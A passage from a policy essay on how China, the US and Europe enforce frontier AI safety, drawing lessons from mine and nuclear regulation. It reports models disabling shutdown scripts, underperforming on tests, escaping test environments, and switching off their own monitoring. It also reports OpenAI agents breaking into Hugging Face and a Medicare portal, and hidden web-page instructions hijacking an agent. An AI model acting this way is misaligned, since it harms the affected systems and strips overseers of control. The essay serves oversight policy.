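The known punishments concern content. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the CAC sanctioned two ByteDance apps that year, Jianying and Jimeng AI, for breaking the rules on labelling AI-generated material. *2026 AI Regulations in China* (China Briefing, 2026) also links that year's tougher enforcement to the labelling rules. ByteDance is one of China's largest technology companies, so the agency is willing to act against powerful firms. There is no known case of it blocking a model for being too dangerous.

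### What the tests measure

The pass marks come from the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025. A company may not train on a source if more than 5 per cent of the material sampled from it is illegal or "unhealthy". At least 90 per cent of the model's sampled answers must be free of 31 listed risks. Eight of the risks involve political and other banned content, such as calls to overthrow the state, and nine involve discrimination. Most of the rest are business misconduct and violations of people's rights, including privacy.

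A 90 per cent pass mark, which allows a model 200 bad answers to 2,000 questions, may be reasonable for offensive or false answers. It would be far too low for questions about how to make a nerve agent, and the list has no separate category for those.

The standard also limits how much a model may refuse. A model must decline obviously extreme questions and answer all others. The earlier version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from the national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260), included guidelines on answering questions about China's political system and history. To pass, a model therefore has to discuss politics in an acceptable way, which is harder to train than avoiding the subject, and Chinese companies have put real effort into it.

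The 2024 version did mention severe risks in its general provisions, which are available in English in ETO AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The committee told companies to watch for long-term dangers, such as models that deceive people or copy themselves, and for the use of AI to make biological or chemical weapons. The 2025 standard has no general provisions chapter.

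Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped to draft the 2025 standard, alongside universities and a research institute of the police ministry. The companies know the technology better than most officials, but they also had a say in tests that they would have to pass. The standard is formally a recommendation, but Tech Jack Solutions points out that companies have to treat it as compulsory once regulators refer to it in their decisions. The standard's translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt that officials can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so often.

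### Guidance on severe risks

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) gives severe risks much more attention. The committee wrote it with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance and released it on 14 September, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, others that deliberately did worse once they recognised a test, and others that broke out of a test environment and into real computer systems to raise their scores. In the preface, the committee warns that AI is beginning to speed up its own improvement and could outrun human control.

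The proposed remedies are mild by comparison. The framework makes promoting innovation the first priority and recommends regulatory "sandboxes", in which companies can try new products with room for error. It also calls for research towards shared rules on catastrophic risks. The framework itself sets no penalty for companies that ignore it. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found the same weakness in the previous version, which addressed the misuse of open models by stating that assessment "should be strengthened". Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* suggests this is because the CAC has been in no hurry to write new binding rules and uses the committee's yearly updates to keep its influence.

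China's binding law on AI is limited. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, has an article on AI that commits the state to support research, improve ethical rules and strengthen risk monitoring. The article does not specify what developers must test or when they must stop work. The amendment also raised the maximum fine for the most serious security failures to 10 million yuan, which is small compared with the cost of training a leading model. Legal scholars have drafted general AI laws, but the legislature has not passed one.

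Courts might fill part of the gap. According to Yablonskaya's *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion in autumn 2026 under which the provider of AI software is liable only if it was at fault. The more autonomous the software, the more care the court expects from its developer. A judge deciding how much care was enough could look to TC260's framework, which would give it some legal weight, but this is only a possibility so far.

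Companies have also made promises. Zhipu (now Z.ai), which makes the GLM models, was the only Chinese firm among the original signatories of the 2024 Seoul commitments on frontier AI safety. Others later joined a domestic pledge. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has published a framework with "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings and "red lines" that a model must not cross. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks but does not publish the results.

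Leading Chinese AI companies rarely publish safety test results for their models. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine of these companies had released by mid-September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that only 31 models could be matched to a published safety result, and that nine of those had one by launch. The count includes models from as far back as 2021, when hardly anyone published such tests, and gives minor releases the same weight as major ones. Even so, a Chinese user choosing a new model will rarely find any evidence about its safety.

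### How Moonshot limited a model's hacking skills

Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, has gone further than the rules require. In July 2026 it released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. British and American government testers published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3 was well behind the leading American models at hacking but ahead of earlier open-weight ones, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

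Three months later Moonshot tried a different approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing cyber-related material from the training text and reinforcement learning exercises while keeping general coding skills. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the finished model scored 81 per cent on the company's hacking test, against 90.5 per cent for a version without these measures. Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

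Removing material from the training data suits an open-weight model, because users can strip out a filter more easily than they can restore a skill the model never learned. But the measures lowered the score by only about a tenth, and the model still did better than its predecessor. Anyone with enough hacking data and computing power could also train some of the missing skill back into the downloaded model.

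There is no sign that a regulator ordered the change. Moonshot announced it about a week after Beijing proposed export controls on AI hacking tools, but a company can't retrain a model of that size in a week. Moonshot may have known the proposal was coming, since officials had been discussing limits with other companies for months. Z.ai was also cautious, releasing GLM-5.3 in stages, as AI Safety in China reported in September. ByteDance has set up a new safety department.

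### Export controls on models

The Chinese filing system covers services offered to the public in mainland China. The 2023 rules do not mention publishing a model's weights for anyone in the world to download. Export controls could give the state a say over such releases.

Officials began private talks in June 2026 about limiting foreign access to advanced models, with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* (2026). On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would ban the export of AI tools that generate malware and restrict the export of tools that find flaws in software. Under Chinese export law, a company can't sell a banned technology abroad and needs a licence to export a restricted one. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls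 as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) and ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) both report that companies must register specified exports in advance until the final list is ready.

Export licensing would let officials ask for a powerful model's test results or refuse permission before it left the country. But AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) lists large exceptions. The draft controls cover installing a restricted model overseas, though foreigners could still use one through a website or an app. Technology that is already public is exempt, which could encourage companies to publish before the list takes effect. Z.ai released the GLM-5.3 weights while the draft was still open for comment. Open-source exports would also get simpler licensing, and AI Safety in China concluded that the controls would not end open-weight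 releases.

The motive is also unclear. The ministries cite the danger of attacks on critical infrastructure and government systems. In July, a DigiChina contributor had asked whether the talk of controls came from concern about safety or fear of losing Chinese know-how. A licensing office trying to protect know-how would hold back the best models whether or not they were dangerous, and would have little reason to act on a dangerous model that stayed in China.

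### Lessons from the mines

The Chinese state acted quickly on problems in coal once leaders made them a priority. Shanxi, for example, merged 2,200 coal companies into 130 in ten months. The state has also moved quickly on AI, with binding rules on services like ChatGPT less than nine months after OpenAI released it in November 2022. In March 2026, when the AI agent OpenClaw became popular, the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make it leak data. The Ministry of State Security followed a week later with a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", according to AI Safety in China. Both documents were advisory. The government would probably act as fast against a model that had caused serious harm, but mining campaigns often faded within months, and an AI campaign could too.

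Local officials have reasons to favour AI companies, as coal counties favoured their mines. Lee notes that officials gain from building data centres and showing that AI is spreading. Some cities also have a financial stake, since state-backed funds in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in Zhipu in 2025. The incentive should be weaker than in coal, because no big city depends on one AI company as Xi County depended on its mine. The CAC also makes the final decision on filings, much as Beijing took coal inspection back from the provinces. Apps need only provincial approval, so favouritism would be easiest there. Nobody appears to have measured whether provincial offices treat local companies more leniently.

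The weakness AI oversight most clearly shares with the mines is that companies supply their own test results. Government tests have done little to correct this so far. The industry ministry's think tank invites companies to register for its safety evaluations, as ChinAI describes, so a developer with something to hide can choose not to register. The think tank's benchmark includes severe risks, but a report that Ding summarises in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report* gave results only for hallucination, the tendency to make up facts. The think tank has disclosed more about coding models. It found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to AI Safety in China.

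Anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it without notifying the developer. Mine owners faced no such check and could warn crews underground before inspectors reached them. This testing is possible only after release, and it can't show what happened inside the company during training. It also doesn't cover closed models such as Alibaba's Qwen4-Max.

Press control probably matters most for incidents inside companies. A report by the advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) describes extensive political and ideological controls on generative AI. Chinese journalists have uncovered cheating with miners' locator cards, so the state tolerates some reporting on safety, but an AI incident has fewer outside witnesses than a mine disaster. The evidence on Chinese AI companies has come largely from abroad, including the SemiAnalysis count and the Kimi K3 tests. Chinese universities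 could provide more of it. They and other Chinese groups produced 57 papers on frontier safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). It isn't clear how much money reaches researchers who are independent of the state and the companies.

### Safety, speech and growth

Some researchers see the beginnings of serious enforcement. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) call the creation of the China AI Safety and Development Association a pivotal moment for the country's governance of frontier AI. The association links Chinese experts with safety institutes abroad, but it can't order a company to do anything. The Carnegie Endowment considered it significant in itself that officials acknowledged the risk of criminals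 misusing open models. Optimists can also point to the filing system, which gives officials a say before release that regulators in many countries lack.

Others think the state is mainly protecting itself. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that parts of the official idea of safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a rule about *anquan* may concern accidents, hackers or dissent. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI risks that began with political security, including fake videos of leaders that could set off unrest. Lee writes that Chinese developers worry more about breaking content rules, which can ruin a business quickly, than about a catastrophe in the distant future.

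The sceptics describe the present system better, because the CAC's tests and known sanctions are mostly about content, while its advice on loss of control is voluntary. The optimists are right that the government could redirect these tests and sanctions towards safety. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing insists on both development and security but has not yet decided how to balance them for open models. Its choice may depend on whether leaders come to see a dangerous model as a threat to their own rule, as they already see uncontrolled speech.

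A shift toward stricter enforcement of frontier safety would be fairly easy to see. TC260 could add questions about hacking and weapons to the filing tests, with a pass mark far above 90 per cent, and companies would have to comply without any new law. The CAC could also ask for these results before a company publishes a model's weights. Models that companies use only internally would be harder to cover, since the filing rules generally leave them out. A developer's staff and agents could use its most capable model for months before anyone outside the company had a right to test it.

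## Enforcing frontier AI safety in the United States and Europe

Western regulators also have little control over models that companies use only internally. Such models caused some of the worst known AI incidents of 2026, including two breaches that no inspector found. In July OpenAI's experimental models broke into Hugging Face, and in September the company told Australia that an internal agent had hacked a government health portal in June.

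### Who can inspect, fine or stop a developer

No authority in the table except the mine regulator, included for comparison, has a right of entry.

| Authority | What it can demand | Right of entry | Highest fine | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | What companies agree to share | No | None | None |
| California attorney general | Reports under the state's AI law, documents by subpoena | No | $1 million per violation of that law | Through a court |
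| New York, from 2027 | Safety plans and incident reports | No | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | None of its own |
| European Commission | Documents, access to the model, source code | No | 3 per cent of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | Can require a developer to withdraw a model from the EU market |
| US mine regulator | Records and access to the whole mine | Yes, at any time | $220,000 for a flagrant violation when Congress set it in 2006, now above $300,000 with inflation | Can order miners out at once |

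American companies don't need federal approval to train or release a frontier model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests models that companies submit voluntarily and models that anyone can download, but it can't fine a developer or delay a release. A 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The White House still opposes strong regulation, and in December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But the Senate had voted 99 to 1 that July to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

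### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish an account of the risks with each new model. They must also send the state's emergency office summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which few other laws require. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

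As passed in 2025, the law counts a loss of control as such an incident only if somebody dies or is injured, although it also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Neither the Hugging Face attack nor the Australian breach physically hurt anyone, so OpenAI may not have had to report them. In August 2026 the company, which had earlier opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

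The duty to follow a published framework makes a company's promises enforceable in court. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports a complaint from the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI breached this duty. The group argues that OpenAI released its Astra models without publishing the risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control.

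When California sued OpenAI on 16 November, it relied on older laws. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's rules on unfair competition and public nuisance, which let the state ask for more than a fine. According to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. But the suit came almost four months after the attack became public, and a trial could take years.

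Bonta alleges that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face over two and a half days, and that OpenAI had missed or ignored signs in earlier weeks that agents were getting out of the test environment. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Bonta had already subpoenaed OpenAI, as the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced in September. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

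These are one side's claims. OpenAI's spokesperson told Associated Press that the suit singles out the company for a problem that every major lab has identified, and that OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports. Still, a mine inspector who suspects a second set of books can look for it, whereas Bonta had to ask for the records and, if the complaint is right, got what OpenAI chose to send.

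New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, resembles SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, to oversee developers. The department's examiners visit banks in person, but the act does not appear to let them visit AI companies.

### The European Commission

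The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks, guard the model against theft and report serious incidents. Most of the leading Western developers have signed a code of practice that spells out these duties, but Meta refused.

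The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, and ask for the source code. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It does not appear to have fined a developer or forced a model off the market.

The size of the possible fine affects whether a developer has a financial reason to fix a safety problem. Suppose a developer sells €20 billion a year, and waiting a month to fix a problem would cost it €200 million. Even a certain $1 million penalty in California would cost less than waiting. The largest European fine would be €600 million, so the developer would do better to wait if it saw more than a one-in-three chance of paying the full amount. Massey Energy paid roughly $2,000 per violation at Upper Big Branch, too little to create a similar incentive.

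The Act gives the Commission no right to inspect a model developer's offices. Its officials already make unannounced inspections in competition cases, where they copy records and seal rooms, so the power would not be new to Europe. An AI inspector would see less in a building than a mine inspector sees underground, because the useful evidence is in the logs of what agents did. The inspector would need the right to open any log without naming it in advance.

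The Act also exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Signatories to the code agree to assess risks during development, but a company that kept its best model for its own staff would avoid most of the law's requirements.

The European and Californian rules have made companies put their practices in writing. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a document describing how its practices match both sets of rules. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the document defines systemic risk as a foreseeable chance of more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. The Hugging Face attack and the Australian breach were both far below these thresholds, so a regulator that waited for an incident of that size would learn nothing from smaller ones like these.

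### Eighty-three days to report a breach

The Australian case shows how much a regulator depends on the company's timetable. Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and texts that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what followed.

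OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching back through billions of agent runs. OpenAI told Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after learning of it. By comparison, a Chinese mine manager has one hour to report an accident. OpenAI sent its report by email to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff read it a day and a half later. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email was sent.

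The agent read program files and settings, and OpenAI found no sign that it had seen patient records. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable, and that OpenAI's chief strategy officer apologised to members of parliament. Australia now plans its own AI regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator would penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents quickly. A review for the government also suggested making it a crime to fail to prevent harm by one's own model. None of these proposals is law yet.

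OpenAI has published more about its failures than most companies would. Fortune reported in October that it had described 19 cases of agent misbehavior. But the California Attorney General writes that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The two counts may use different definitions, but if they don't, the public had seen about a quarter of the cases, and the higher count came out only because a state was investigating. OpenAI has also found that agents working inside the company could suppress or switch off the monitoring meant to catch them.

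### When a company stops itself

The most drastic safety measure of 2026 came from a developer, not a government. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training, which was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The company resumed on 1 October.

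The pause was real and presumably expensive. It followed an earlier slowdown in August, which OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes to the Hugging Face attack and to early signs that Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities. But OpenAI itself decided that eleven days had been enough, whereas an American inspector who orders miners out of a tunnel also decides when they go back.

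Most leading developers have a safety framework that provides for such pauses. METR, a research group that tests models, compared these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they commonly include commitments to halt development if a model develops a dangerous ability before the safeguards for it are ready. The value of these commitments depends largely on who can invoke them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the leaders. The advisers therefore work for the people they may have to stop, as did the Boeing engineers who checked the 737 MAX for the government.

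The framework sometimes has practical effects. On 1 September, Astra became the first model to receive OpenAI's highest danger rating for hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that this rating required stronger safeguards. The company released the model that month.

OpenAI has since borrowed the safety case from other dangerous industries. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to document why a large reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error, is safe before continuing it. The paper concedes that such documents can't yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors. OpenAI already had an argument of this kind in September, and it rested on the false assumption that the model could not reach the internet. Safety cases can still be useful, because somebody can test a written assumption. But in the British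 offshore industry a regulator has to accept the case, whereas OpenAI wrote and judged its own.

Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) reports that OpenAI ended live internet access during frontier training in October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out controls for research, internal use and public release, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 adds in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that a central system can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. An outside inspector could check this claim more easily than most promises about AI, by timing the cutoff.

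### Employees, courts and insurers

Workers know things that inspectors don't. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. They say that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely, and that both companies have struggled to contain those models in tests. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want to stop training new models. Several fear that executives will put profits first.

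These accounts are anonymous, and worried staff are more likely to call a reporter. The companies did not flatly contradict the accounts. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and warned that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". That is a fair objection to the compromise some employees favour, in which companies use their best models themselves and sell only the results. The compromise would also leave most regulators unable to see those models.

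The law only partly protects AI employees who report safety concerns. SB 53 protects staff whose job involves managing the gravest risks, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous reporting channel inside the company. An engineer on another team who notices a danger may not be covered. EU whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Legal protection was not the only problem at Upper Big Branch, where miners had a free federal hotline but were afraid to use it. AI researchers are in a stronger position, since a rival would hire most of them within weeks. But many own shares in their employer, and a public warning could cost them a lot of money.

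Lawsuits are multiplying, mostly over harm to chatbot users. Florida sued OpenAI in June under product-liability and negligence law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026), and the Florida Attorney General wants to hold chief executive Sam Altman personally liable. At least eight states had brought such cases by November. These lawsuits may well make chatbots safer for teenagers. They do less to prevent rare disasters, because a company can't pay more in damages than it owns.

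Insurance could help enforce AI safety if insurers wanted the business. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from corporate policies. Nuclear power had the same difficulty, which Congress solved by requiring American reactor owners to buy liability cover and to pay into a shared fund if any reactor has a very large accident. Each owner can therefore lose money through another's carelessness. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the owners also set up an institute whose teams inspect one another's plants. Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how that peer pressure worked, with the federal regulator always in the background.

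OpenAI has promised to build voluntary standards with other developers, "with or without government support". The nuclear example suggests that government support matters. AI developers do not currently need a licence or insurance, so they cannot lose either by failing a peer inspection.

### Borrowing from the inspection, audit and publicity experiments

California's randomly chosen safety inspections reduced injuries. But there are only about 15 frontier AI developers in the world, so an inspector could visit them all instead of choosing some at random. The inspector should instead randomize the day of each visit and the records to open.

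Even then, sampling could easily miss losses of control. If the 80 or so losses of control were found in a review of at least two billion runs, they occurred in at most one run in 25 million. An inspector who read a million runs chosen at random would have at most about a 4 per cent chance of finding even one. It would be better to test the company's own monitoring. The inspector could stage an escape in a randomly chosen run every week and see whether the monitors notice, much as American officials test airport screeners by trying to smuggle fake weapons past them.

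Auditors paid from a common pool, as in Gujarat, would be easy to finance. A 0.1 percent levy on the sales of one developer with revenue of $20 billion would raise $20 million, more than the Chemical Safety Board spends in a year. The regulator would assign testers at random, pay them a flat fee, and have another team repeat some of the tests. The repeat tests should work better than they did for factory smoke, because a developer can store an exact copy of the model for the second team. Finding auditors would be harder than paying them, because few people have the skills and many of those who do hope to work for a developer one day.

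Current law falls well short of this. The European code calls for outside testers in many cases but lets the developer choose them. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required yearly independent audits, and the later SB 53 left that requirement out.

Publicity would be the cheapest enforcement tool. An American regulator's press releases about fines improved safety at neighbouring workplaces, apparently because employers feared how their own workers would react. Frontier developers compete hard for staff, so they should be at least as sensitive to their workers' reactions. A regulator should publicise concealment and delay rather than the number of incidents, so that it doesn't punish companies for reporting honestly. For example, it could publicise that OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for 29 days without telling Australia.

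### A single government-run project

Some people think the American government should build the most powerful AI itself instead of regulating private developers. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most mental work. The government could merge the leading companies' staff and computers, or it could hire the companies as contractors, which is how it has run its nuclear weapons plants.

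The safety argument for a single project starts with competition. Each company fears that a rival will go ahead if it waits, and the employees who spoke to Mills fear that their executives therefore won't wait. A single project would have no American rival, and one order could stop it. The state could also protect it better from spies and assign safety researchers who now work for competing companies to the same problems.

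Forethought, a research institute that studies the effects of advanced AI, examined these claims in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). It found the effects on racing and security unclear. A single project would end the contest among Western companies but could alarm China into going faster. It would also leave fewer organisations to protect but attract far more determined attempts at theft. The risk of concentrated power was clearer, since whoever controlled the only leading AI would have no rival to check them. Forethought tentatively concluded that centralising would do more harm than good, while stressing its uncertainty.

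*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, adds the military objection that a rival state might sabotage a project it feared rather than wait for it to succeed. But the case for merging gets stronger as the private race gets worse. One cautious project might be worth the risk of concentrated power if the alternative were five companies that could not contain their own models. A government project would not necessarily be cautious, however. The arms race made the weapons plants hurry even though nobody there was trying to make a profit.

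If the government ran an AI project, it would also have to inspect it. Government self-supervision went badly at the weapons plants and well in the Navy's reactor programme. An AI project could copy the Navy by counting small faults and using examiners, who would work for a separate agency and have security clearance and the legal power to halt a training run. Congress would have to protect that agency's budget and director from the people running the project. The existing watchdogs, the departmental inspectors general, have been losing staff.

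Secrecy would be the greatest obstacle to enforcing safety in a state-run AI project. Hugging Face noticed an attack on its systems and told OpenAI, and the attack soon became public. Had the attacker been a classified federal project, officials could have cited national security to keep the attack secret, and Australia might never have received its email. California probably could not have sued either, because a state needs Congress's permission to penalise a federal agency. Ohio learned this when it tried to fine the Department of Energy.

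A government can also take the power to stop a company's work without taking over the company. Britain did something similar with its coal mines in 1942, and deaths there fell during the war. An AI regulator with this power could order a pause like OpenAI's in September and decide when it ends. The United States has no such regulator. The European Commission can order a model off the market, but by then the company has already trained it and may have been using it for months.
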